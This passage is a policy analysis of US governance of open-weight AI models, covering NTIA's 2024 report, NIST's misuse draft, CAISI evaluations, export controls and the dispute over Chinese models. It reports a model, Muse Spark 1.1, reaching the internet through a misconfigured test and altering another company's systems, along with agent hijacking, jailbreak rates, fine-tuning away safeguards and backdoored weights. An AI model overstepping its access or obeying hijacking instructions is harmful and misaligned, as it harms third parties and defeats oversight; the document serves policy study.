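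NTIA did not estimate the size of any of these costs and benefits, so its lists alone could not settle the matter. The advantage of monitoring was that officials could begin before they knew how dangerous open models were. The three options overlap, and NTIA used parts of each. It wanted the government to monitor open models, subsidize some and keep the power to restrict others.

### What NTIA recommended

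Supporters and opponents of open release can each quote half of NTIA's recommendation. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* concluded that officials "should not restrict the wide availability" of dual-use foundation models' weights "at this time." It also advised preserving the option to restrict "certain classes of model weights in the future."

NTIA recommended monitoring partly because a ban on publishing weights would reduce the evidence needed to judge the ban, since researchers and regulators would learn less about what people do with them. This is a good argument about benefits, which are hard to observe until people use a model. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, since officials would want to discover those before release and can test a closed model for them.

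NTIA also admitted that the United States did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of the risks from foundation models and respond to them effectively. Building that capacity was a large part of each of the three steps in its plan.

### Collecting evidence

NTIA wanted the government to encourage audits of foundation models and, where it had the authority, to require them for certain closed models, especially those more capable than any advanced open model. It also wanted independent researchers to have access to such models. It advised the government to set criteria for which models developers should test before publishing the weights. The results would be public as far as possible.

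NTIA focused on closed models, which it called "leading indicators," because they gave early warning of what open models would be able to do. Such warning matters more for open models than for most products because officials cannot order a recall once harm appears.

NTIA recommended tracking how open and closed models perform on complex tasks over time, so that officials can estimate how long they have before open models reach a dangerous capability. In an invented example, the best closed model solves 40 percent of a set of difficult hacking tasks in January and 60 percent in July. The best open model reaches 40 percent in September, eight months behind. If the lag stays the same, an open model will reach 60 percent the following March. In September, officials who consider 60 percent dangerous would therefore have six months left.

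Besides the models themselves, NTIA wanted agencies to study privacy, law and how AI affects people's behavior. It also wanted the government to support outside researchers with grants and computing power, and it pointed to the Department of Energy's supercomputers as one resource for the government's own work.

The evidence would inform what NTIA called a portfolio of risk cases, including unlikely ones. For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each and a set of possible responses. Some indicators would be technical, such as an AI agent's ability to manipulate its surroundings. Others would be societal, such as how widely people use a system or how easily they can buy a dangerous material. Officials would consider a response when an indicator crossed its threshold, but no response would be automatic.

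### The policymaking runway

The policymaking runway is the lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones. In that time, officials would have to notice a new capability, judge how dangerous it is, choose a response and put it into effect.

The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). If testing and evaluation took three months, officials would have one to four months left to act. An ordinary federal rule, with a proposal, public comments and a final version, usually takes much longer. Agencies can sometimes issue an interim final rule first and consider comments afterward, but they still need to know what the rule should say.

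A short runway is therefore a strong reason to agree on thresholds and responses in advance. It is also a reason to test closed models before release, because the runway begins when the capability appears, even if no one in government has noticed it.

### Ten factors for choosing which models to watch

NTIA proposed ten factors for deciding which models deserve attention. The order had used the first two as thresholds:

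1. The number of parameters.
2. The computing resources used in training.
3. The training data, including its quality, its confidentiality and how hard it would be to reproduce.
4. The model's architecture and training methods.
5. Its versatility, or the range of tasks it can perform.
6. Specific uses that could cause harm.
7. How many people, organizations and systems use the model or feel its effects.
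8. Emergence, which is the ability to do tasks for which nobody trained it.
9. Its measured performance on particular tasks, including how it interacts with people.
10. The kinds of information it can process, such as text, images or genetic data.

This list would catch models that a parameter count misses. A small biological model trained on confidential data about viruses would score low on size but high on data, harmful uses and kinds of information. The seventh factor covers ordinary models, which can do a lot of harm if millions of people rely on them.

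The ten factors do not form a rule, because NTIA gave them no weights and said their importance would vary with the situation. A developer could not use them to predict whether officials would want to examine its model, whereas it can easily check whether the model has 10 billion parameters. The list works better as a guide for analysts choosing what to test than as the legal boundary of a restriction.

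### When to act

NTIA advised the government to consider intervening once a risk crossed its threshold, "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit." Elsewhere it wrote that the risks should "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits, which sounds like a lower standard. It defined neither word, but under either version developers could still publish a model whose risks only slightly exceeded its benefits.

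The strongest intervention NTIA described was a complete ban on distributing a model, including through an API. A milder one would let the public use the model only through a hosted service. NTIA suggested that officials might rely on existing laws such as the Export Administration Act, but it did not examine the legal authority in detail. Congress had largely replaced that act in 2018.

NTIA expected that in many cases the most effective measures would not involve the weights. The government could restrict physical materials or access to datasets on CBRN weapons, companies could improve their filters for fraudulent email, and online platforms could remove abusive images faster. Unlike restrictions on publication, such measures also work against people who already have a dangerous model.

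### The decision matrix

An appendix shows how a risk case might work. The risk is that AI models increase the number of people who could make a weapon, so that a domestic attacker becomes more likely. Evaluators would ask how much specialized training a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help, and where that person can get the materials. NTIA listed four possible responses:

- 0: Do nothing.
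- 1: For certain classes of models, restrict both open weights and the use of closed models.
- 2: Limit who can obtain particular materials.
- 3: Put security controls on fine-tuning closed models through an API with certain types of data.

The answers to the two questions determine which responses an agency should consider:

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's graduate or hobbyist | Master's graduate | Doctoral graduate |
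|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local store or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light legal burden | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, someone with a specialized master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The agency should then consider restricting the relevant models or the materials.

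If it chooses the materials, tracking purchases would move the case down one row, to the light legal burden, where the choice is the same. Licensing both buyers and sellers would move it to the bottom row, where the matrix's recommendation is to do nothing more, so for this graduate, strict control of materials can replace control of the model.

If a better model let a hobbyist make the same weapon, the case would move one column to the left. Even with heavy regulation of materials, the only response listed there is to restrict the models. No cell in the doctoral column calls for this. NTIA seems to assume that a society can tolerate a danger that only a few experts could bring about, but not one that almost anybody could.

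The matrix leaves out some factors that matter elsewhere in NTIA's advice, including the model's benefits and whether its weights are already public. If they are, restricting them would be too late. NTIA expected experts to consider how much help the model adds, but the matrix records only who can make the weapon with it. It is unclear why controls on API fine-tuning are an option for a master's graduate who shops at a local store but not for one who uses a specialty supplier. NTIA presented the matrix as an illustration of how officials might decide, and told them to leave real cases to specialists.

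### How the report went over

NTIA presented its conclusions as good news for open models. In the fact sheet issued with the report on July 30, NTIA (2024) begins by describing its recommendations as "in support of" making the key components of powerful models widely available, and also says that the government should refrain from restricting "currently available systems." In the report itself, NTIA went further and advised against blocking new releases for the time being. A promise limited to existing models would have had little effect, because nobody can recall weights that are already public.

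Organizations that had opposed restrictions, such as GitHub and Databricks, got the immediate result they wanted. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had asked the government to prepare controls without imposing them yet, and NTIA's advice to monitor came close to that. The advice was further from the position of the Center for AI Policy, which wanted to keep the weights of high-risk models private from the start.

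Aaronson's later criticism was mainly about how NTIA handled the comments. Özcan and colleagues propose putting the burden of proof on developers, which would reverse NTIA's default. Under NTIA's approach, developers can publish when evidence is lacking, so the safety of that approach depends on how well the government monitors.

### The 2025 AI Action Plan

The Trump administration followed the permissive part of this advice and went further by promoting open models. In *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), the White House called for leading American open models "founded on American values" and treated their spread abroad as a strategic advantage. It left the choice between open and closed release to developers but wanted the government to create a supportive environment for open models.

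The plan recommended giving start-ups and academics better access to computing power, partly through the national AI research resource that NTIA had also favored. It gave NTIA the new job of bringing companies and others together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. In 2023, Biden had asked the agency to study whether such models were too dangerous to publish.

The plan kept monitoring but changed its emphasis. CAISI was to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks, including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons, and to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. The plan also called for agencies to recruit leading AI researchers. On biological weapons, it recommended that federally funded institutions buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers properly. This measure resembles the second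 response in NTIA's matrix because it controls materials rather than the model.

The White House has not always given open models the same prominence. Its August 2026 strategy on technology and national security mentions neither open weights nor open-source software, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The strategy does name AI as a critical technology and describes its lists as incomplete, so the omission is only weak evidence of a change in policy.

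### What CAISI tested

Soon after the report, the government began to collect the evidence NTIA wanted. In August 2024, AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The agreements provided the early look at closed models that NTIA had in mind, except that access depended on the companies' consent.

CAISI, the renamed AISI, published its first large evaluation of open-weight models on September 30, 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and other agencies.

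| Subject | What CAISI found |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | One US model cost 35 percent less on average for similar performance |
| Hijacking of AI agents | Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task |
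| Jailbreaking | With a common technique, R1-0528 went along with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

The hijacking result matters most to businesses, including those that choose a model for its low price. An agent that reads a company's email may come across a message written to hijack it. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details.

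The jailbreaking result is less informative about determined attackers, who can fine-tune away the refusals of open models, including gpt-oss, so the difference between 94 and 8 percent could soon disappear. A model's abilities matter more to these attackers than whether it refuses requests, so CAISI's cyber scores are more relevant to NTIA's question. In September 2025, the best DeepSeek model scored well below the best American one on those tests.

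NTIA would also have wanted such a study to estimate the lag in months, because officials cannot tell from a gap in scores alone how long they have. And it would have wanted a threshold set before the test, so that a score would lead to a decision. CAISI has since evaluated newer Chinese open-weight models, but no agency appears to have published a set of indicators, thresholds and responses like the one in NTIA's appendix. Without one, an evaluation can inform buyers and hurt a developer's reputation, but officials have to debate how to respond from scratch each time.

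### The 2026 testing framework and its exemption

After Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI, the White House drew up a voluntary framework for examining the cybersecurity risks of new models, but had not made it public. Three people familiar with the policy anonymously told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that the framework would focus on the most advanced products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-weight models. Their account did not distinguish between American and foreign open models.

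Part of this fits NTIA's advice. If closed models gain dangerous abilities first, it makes sense to examine them first, and the results will help officials predict what open models will soon be able to do. Exempting models that trail the leading ones by several months also saves effort.

But NTIA had also wanted criteria for testing some open models before their developers published the weights. Results from closed models can show that a capability is coming, but not whether a particular open model has it, so they cannot replace those tests. They also provide no warning in fields such as biological design where open models may lead. NTIA had also wanted test results to be public as far as possible, but this framework was secret.

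*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) illustrates what the exemption could mean. An outside testing company set up a cybersecurity test incorrectly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argued that this plan was no reason to test the new version less.

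He also considered the objection that testing open models is pointless because users can remove their safeguards. He replied that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, which is true, but doing so is much easier with the weights. A better reply is that testers can remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results are useful to officials no matter how quickly users could remove the safeguards.

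MacCarthy cites a demonstration in which an open-weight Chinese model without its safeguards answered a request for help in making poliovirus. This shows that the model no longer refused, but not that its answer was correct or more useful than a library book, the comparison NTIA had asked for.

With the exemption, the government probably gives up more early access to American open models than to Chinese ones. Meta or Reflection AI might well agree to submit a model to the US government before release, but a Chinese developer is unlikely to. CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it without the developer's cooperation, but only after release, when testing can no longer prevent a dangerous publication.

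Besides asking for tests, MacCarthy wanted the government to ban open models that fail them, and argued that it could enforce a ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. This could keep a model away from most businesses and casual users, but would do less against a capable group that shares files privately. MacCarthy conceded that services outside US jurisdiction were a real obstacle, and proposed cooperation with China to address it.

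### Export controls on weights

NTIA had singled out export controls as the existing legal tool for limiting access to weights, and the government has used them, though on closed models. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a rule covering advanced chips and certain closed weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the rule for broadly excluding published weights because this left most open-source development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

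On June 12, 2026, the department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Anthropic restored them on July 1. The order could cut off access only because the models were closed. If the publisher of an open-weight model had received the same order, people who had already downloaded the model could have kept using it.

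Khawam argued that export controls can still work after publication, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious one, because the largest open-weight models need specialized hardware. On November 15, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule to keep foreign users from evading chip controls by renting computers in third countries. The announcement does not mention model weights. Chip controls could slow the training of future models and make large ones harder to run, but they do little to restrict the use of models small enough to run on a personal device.

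A rule on the weights themselves would also face the free-speech objection that commenters raised in 2024. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

### The dispute over Chinese models

By the summer of 2026, much of the argument in Washington had moved from what Americans may publish to what they may download. The administration was weighing limits on Chinese open-weight models. The measures reportedly included trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table."

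MacCarthy traces the idea partly to complaints about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. American companies accused Chinese ones of copying their closed models this way. Export controls are poorly suited to this problem because they govern what leaves the country. Putting a Chinese developer on a block-list could cut it off from American suppliers, but its weights would still be on the internet.

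Thirty-two companies and industry groups replied on July 24 with a letter against premature restrictions. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM among the signatories. Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models, also joined, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). More than 230 others eventually signed.

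The letter, which Microsoft (2026) posted, repeats many arguments from NTIA's docket, including those about competition and dependence on one supplier. Its signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks," such as that nobody can reliably trace or reverse modified versions. But they argued that attackers were already using advanced AI, so defenders needed models of comparable ability.

That argument is strongest for organizations that can act on what a model finds. A software company can use an open model to find a flaw before an attacker does, and then fix it. A small hospital may not install the fix for months, and until then an attacker can use the same model against it. The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, open or closed.

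The August reports of the exemption suggested that the companies had largely won. MacCarthy attributed this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. He thought the campaign had gone too far, since companies can oppose a ban without opposing tests. Congress then took up a bill to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

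Some lawmakers wanted more caution. In a letter to Lutnick that his office published, Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, warned that Chinese model weights could contain backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular input sets off. He added that audits provide only limited assurance. NTIA had mainly studied the risk of malicious people misusing a model, whereas Cotton was worried that a model with hidden malicious behavior could harm people who used it legitimately.

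On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report. They found that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely because the models were cheap, adaptable and almost as good as the leading models, and that the United States had no open alternative at the price and performance customers wanted. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

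The committees compared the situation with Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese makers of telephone network equipment, whose products cost billions of dollars to remove from American networks. The comparison is limited because a company can often replace a model by downloading another one, without removing physical equipment, and a model running on the company's own servers does not automatically send data to its developer. But switching may still be expensive for a business that has fine-tuned a model and built its products around it.

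The finding most relevant to NTIA's advice is that much of this use is hard to track. NTIA had suggested that the government track how widely a system is adopted, as an indicator. More than two years later, congressional committees conducting an investigation still had to recommend that the country "Know What Is Running." They also wanted to build an American alternative, share information about threats and punish the illicit extraction of American models' capabilities.

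### The software industry's December appeal

On December 2, 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA) urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that companies in every sector benefit from them, including through lower AI costs. The BSA had earlier advised NTIA to wait for better evidence of marginal risk. Dille (2026) reported the appeal in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, less than two weeks after the House committees published their findings.

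BSA had set out a fuller program in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026). BSA's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, asked the government for practical guidance on checking where an open model came from and whether anyone had tampered with it. She also wanted federal agencies to judge products on performance and security without excluding those built on open models, and she wanted the government to fund shared defensive tools, such as tests and reference datasets.

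These requests would help with the risks that Cotton and the House committees described, and the shared tests would provide some of the evidence NTIA wanted. Espinel's broader principle was to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release." This works well for a bank or an airline, which regulators can find and penalize if it uses a model carelessly, but less well for an anonymous attacker. The principle also gives the developer no duty to check what a model can do before publishing it.

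## What NIST's first draft on misuse asked of developers

NIST released a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as NIST AI 800-1, on July 26, the last of the 270 days that Biden's order allowed. The draft advises the companies that build the models, and it came out four days before NTIA's report to the president. AISI wrote the draft and took comments until September 9.

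The draft has no legal force. NIST called its contents "voluntary best practices" in the announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*. Developers could use other methods, but NIST suggested they document why those methods work at least as well.

### Which developers and which harms

NIST addressed the draft mainly to a model's initial developer, the company that trains it, because that company has the most influence over what the model can do, who gets access and which safeguards it has. A cloud company that leads the deployment of someone else's model would share the responsibility. NIST also expected auditors, government agencies and companies that build products on the model to help manage misuse, but gave them little specific advice.

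The harms include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, deception, child sexual abuse material and sexual images of real people made without their consent. NIST left out bias, false answers and accidents. In *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked for later guidance on accidents and on models with the wrong goals.

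NIST used the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which requires at least "tens of billions" of parameters. In an endnote, it acknowledged that people can also misuse many smaller, specialized models, including some image generators. The draft names sexual abuse imagery as a harm, but it does not cover many of the models that offenders use to make it, a problem NTIA's report shared.

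### Seven objectives, from forecasting to disclosure

NIST organized its advice into seven objectives and 21 practices. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents the developer could share with the public or selected outsiders.

The first objective is to anticipate misuse, starting before the developer builds the model. The developer writes threat profiles, each combining a capability, someone who might abuse it, and the harmful task they might carry out. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses the model's skill at finding software flaws to break into hospital networks. For each profile, the developer estimates the damage, how often people might try, and whether other defenses would stop the harm however good the model was. The developer also forecasts the new model's abilities by comparing it with similar models. NIST suggested documenting both the forecasts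 and the later measurements, which would let outsiders check how well the developer predicts.

The second objective is to plan. The developer sets a limit on acceptable risk for each profile and writes a roadmap for security and safeguards, including what it will do if the risks grow faster than the protections.

The third objective covers theft of the model's weights, because a thief who has them can avoid every control on the developer's servers. NIST advised developers to consider both hackers and their own employees, and to estimate the risk based on the model's expected capabilities and the chance of theft. If the risk is too high, developers should adjust or halt development until they have better security. They should also document their security measures and the evidence they used to judge the risk of theft.

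The fourth objective is to measure the risk. Testers can begin with cheap automated tasks that are easier than the harmful task itself. A model that fails them probably lacks the dangerous ability, but if it does well, testers need to run more realistic tests. A red team then tries to get past the safeguards. NIST wanted the team to include outside experts with no stake in the result, and developers to compare the team's resources with a real attacker's. If the team has two weeks and an attacker could spend a year, the developer might give the team extra access or an easier task. The developer would also describe each capability test in enough detail for others to repeat it.

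Under the fifth objective, the developer decides whether to release the model. It considers what access each form of release would give a malicious person, adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, and gathers evidence that they work before relying on them. If the remaining risk is too high, it changes, delays or cancels the release. If it goes ahead, it records why it considered the risk acceptable.

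The sixth objective is for developers to watch for misuse after release and respond to it. They would monitor their API and website, ask other companies that distribute the model to do the same, and prepare for emergencies. They would also protect employees who report problems, promise not to sue researchers who test the model in good faith, and pay rewards to people who find flaws.

The last objective is transparency. NIST recommended that developers regularly publish reports on test results, safeguards and training data, and report verified misuse to AI incident databases. It also wanted them to disclose their risk management practices to independent people free to publicize the company's failures, which matters because nobody else would enforce the practices.

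### What the draft advised on published weights

NIST spread its advice on open-weight models over several practices, an appendix and the endnotes instead of giving them their own chapter. The trade association SIIA objected more generally that the draft presumed dual-use models were all alike.

For testing, NIST advised developers to assess what an attacker could do with the weights and other tools, and to account for any gap between the effort testers put into improving the model's performance and the effort an attacker could. It also advised red teams to consider every level of access, from an API to the weights, and find the lowest level at which their attacks succeed. If a team can carry out an attack only with the weights, the developer may have good reason to offer an API but not release the weights.

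NIST treated publishing weights as one kind of deployment, like opening an API, and said developers should do either only when they have adequately managed the misuse risk. But it warned that sharing weights can "significantly limit options" for monitoring and responding to misuse. It also warned that letting customers fine-tune a closed model can make jailbreaking harder to prevent.

Only two of NIST's recommendations for the period after publication were specific to open weights. NIST said that a developer that cannot monitor users directly should consider other ways to detect patterns of misuse, but it named none. It also said that a developer that cannot withdraw access should plan how incidents will affect its decisions about future models.

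The appendix lists possible safeguards. One is to "consider when it is appropriate" to make weights widely available. Another is to train the model so that its safeguards are harder to remove by fine-tuning. In an endnote, NIST added that developers should weigh limits on access against the benefits of openness, including safety research, and that such limits work only if nobody steals the weights.

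NIST did not recommend keeping all powerful models closed, but its conditions are harder for open-weight developers to meet because the evidence they gather before release has to justify a decision they cannot reverse.

### A developer prepares to publish its weights

A company that plans to publish its model's weights can follow most of the draft's recommendations before release, but only some of them afterward.

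| Task | Can the company follow the advice? |
|---|---|
| Write threat profiles and estimate harm | Yes |
| Set risk limits and plan safeguards | Yes, but the plan cannot depend on controlling the published copies |
| Prevent theft | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
| Test capabilities and use red teams | Yes, including on copies without safeguards |
| Add safeguards | Partly, because users can remove them or run the model without them |
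| Monitor misuse | Only on its own services and those of cooperating hosts |
| Withdraw access or update safeguards | Only on services it controls; people keep their downloaded copies |
| Protect employees who report problems, support researchers and pay for bug reports | Yes |
| Publish test results and report incidents | Yes, though it will learn of fewer incidents |

In drawing up the threat profiles, a company would be mistaken to assume that safeguards will stop amateurs who don't know how to remove them. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and share the altered model with everyone else. Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, wrote the framework together.

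Protecting the weights from theft is useful even if the company intends to release them, because the final tests could still lead it to cancel the release. Cancelling would be pointless if someone had already stolen the weights.

OpenAI faced the same situation with gpt-oss in 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company did much of its safety work in advance. It filtered dangerous biological material out of the training data, and its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results of its malicious fine-tuning. Outside experts commented on the testing method, and OpenAI listed which of their recommendations it adopted and which it did not.

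Tse and colleagues consider filtering one of the most durable defenses available for open-weight models. In research they cite, by contrast, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. But filtering doesn't stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents to work from, or connecting it to a search engine that finds them.

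Suppose that two months after the release, criminals use the model to break into corporate networks. The developer cannot suspend their accounts, as the provider of a closed model could, and may first hear of the attacks from a security firm. It can publish a safer version, but users have to choose to install it, and the criminals have no reason to.

Tse and colleagues suggest some of the indirect monitoring methods that NIST did not name. A developer can study how people misuse comparable closed models, check modified versions on public hosting sites, and exchange warnings with other companies. These methods can reveal common kinds of misuse but are unlikely to detect a group that runs its own copy in private.

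The company could also delay publishing the weights. NIST's appendix suggests giving a model to a small audience first and expanding access while watching for misuse. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3 in 2026. It had vetted security partners examine the model first, then broadened access and offered an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

### How much risk is acceptable

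NIST advised each developer to set its own risk threshold for every threat profile, but it gave no numbers. Developers should take into account how much the model would reduce the cost of an attack, increase its scale, or add to the number of people capable of it. They should also consider their legal obligations and weigh the model's benefits against its risks.

NIST also suggested a margin of safety between the measured risk and the limit, with a wider margin for severe or uncertain risks. Suppose a company will not release a model that enables more than 25 percent of amateurs to complete a hacking exercise, and testers measure 20 percent with the safeguards removed. That five-point margin may be enough for a closed model, because the company can react if attackers improve. It is much weaker for published weights, because the company cannot withdraw them if better software tools push the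 rate past the limit to 28 percent a year later.

The main weakness of this approach is that the company sets the limit, judges its own compliance and profits from the release, while other people suffer most of the harm. NIST even advised companies to revise their thresholds when the expected benefits increase. Two developers could follow this advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers' approaches to reducing risk vary widely.

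Tse and colleagues also rely on judgment, but they would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. NIST asked developers to consider the effects of wider access but did not say how much stricter they should be.

### Comparison with existing tools

NIST asked developers assessing a threat profile to estimate how much their model would help an attacker compared with other resources the attacker could use, "such as other machine learning models and digital tools." The accompanying endnote cites Kapoor and colleagues' paper on marginal risk and RAND's study of biological attacks. NIST also cautioned that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than a foundation model, and that controls on physical materials may do more to prevent harm.

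This comparison can include dangers that open and closed models pose equally, which NTIA's marginal-risk test excludes. NIST advised developers of either kind of model to manage such a danger if the model helped attackers more than the attackers' existing tools did.

NIST also recommended comparing new models with older ones to save work on testing. If a new model performs much like an older one with known misuse risks, the developer may be able to rely on the older model's test results.

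OpenAI's gpt-oss did well on a test of practical biological knowledge, even though OpenAI's results for the model were reassuring when compared with both its own "High" danger level and existing open models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on the test, and that the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

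### Advice for companies and advice for government

NIST's advice was compatible with NTIA's conclusion. NTIA considered when the government should restrict the publication of weights and found too little evidence to recommend doing so, while NIST advised individual companies on whether and how to release their own models. A company can decide that a model is too dangerous to publish even if the government has no good reason to ban a whole class of models.

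NTIA and NIST both left developers free to publish, but they placed the burden of proof differently. NTIA advised the government not to restrict publication until there is significant evidence of danger. NIST advised that a developer with reason to think people could misuse its model should measure the risk and bring it within an acceptable limit before publishing.

The documents NIST asked developers to produce could have supplied much of the evidence that NTIA wanted the government to collect, such as capability forecasts, red-team results and reports of misuse. But producing them was voluntary, and developers could choose to share many of the documents only with selected outsiders instead of the public.

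## What open-source and safety groups said about the first NIST draft

The U.S. AI Safety Institute (2024) stopped taking comments on September 9, six weeks after NTIA published its report, so groups that favored openness could quote one Commerce Department agency against another. Most of the groups filed at about the same time and addressed only NIST. Where one group seems to answer another, it had usually just anticipated the argument.

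AISI had asked how the guidance could better reflect the effect of a developer's release method on misuse risk, and this question became the main dispute. Mozilla, business groups and several think tanks replied that NIST had written the draft mainly for closed models. AI safety organizations wanted firmer and more exact advice, and some wanted more caution about publishing weights. University researchers and civil liberties groups often agreed with part of each position.

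### Risk against a baseline or in absolute terms

TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, objected most sharply. Jung (2024), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, wrote that NTIA and NIST had taken "irreconcilable positions" on open models. NTIA had weighed the risks and benefits that openness adds. In Jung's reading, NIST told developers to control misuse risk before publishing, regardless of how risky the alternatives already were or how useful the model would be. He granted that NIST asked developers to compare a new model with existing ones, but complained that the comparison left out benefits.

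Jung overstated the conflict when he wrote that NIST mentioned weighing benefits only once, in a note on the last page. NIST also advised developers to weigh them when setting risk limits. In a joint filing, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) and Data & Society, a research institute, thanked NIST for raising benefits "in several places" (CDT and Data & Society 2024). They worried that companies would exaggerate the benefits, and wanted developers to document how they weighed them. They noted that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had frameworks for release decisions, but that none of the frameworks explained in detail how to balance risks, benefits and costs.

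The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI development, asked NIST to adopt NTIA's marginal-risk standard explicitly. Mozilla (2024) wanted the glossary to define "misuse risk" as marginal risk, "not the absolute risk." That definition would also apply to closed models. A closed model that helps scammers exactly as much as competing models do would have no misuse risk, so its developer would have no reason under the guidance to block the scammers, even if it could do so with little effort.

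Four researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, two of whom had helped develop the concept of marginal risk, explained how to set the baseline. They pointed out that attackers can improve an old model by building better software around it or running it many times (Princeton CITP, 2024). These gains can be as large as those from a new generation of models.

In an invented example, an old model solves 20 percent of a set of hacking tasks in one attempt and 45 percent in ten. A new model solves 40 percent in one attempt. A tester who compares only single attempts will think the new model doubles the danger, although attackers can already solve 45 percent by giving the old model ten attempts. The tester also has to give the new model ten attempts, because it might then solve 70 percent.

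For cases where marginal risk is low, the Princeton researchers suggested alternatives to delaying a release, such as giving software companies early access so they can find and fix flaws. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) preferred rules based on harms already observed and considered NTIA's approach second best. However, harm from publishing a model's weights can be observed only after the decision to publish them.

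The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by contrast, proposed absolute limits on risk. MIRI (2024) gave the example of a developer promising not to deploy a model if doing so would create more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing over 1,000 people. Such a limit doesn't rise when competitors release dangerous models, but it can still let risk accumulate. If 20 releases each carried exactly that chance, independently, the chance of at least one such disaster would be about 2 percent.

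MIRI conceded that nobody had a good way to tell whether a model had crossed such a limit. So for the most severe risks, it wanted developers to make a "safety case" (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) and have independent experts assess it.

Researchers connected with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, proposed a way around the measurement problem. In *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024) distinguished risk thresholds, based on the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, based on what a model can do. A company would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, using threat models and studies of how much AI helps people. It would test the model for those capabilities and deploy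 it only if the model lacked them or had adequate protections. For published weights, the decision would depend mostly on the capabilities, since users can remove many of the protections.
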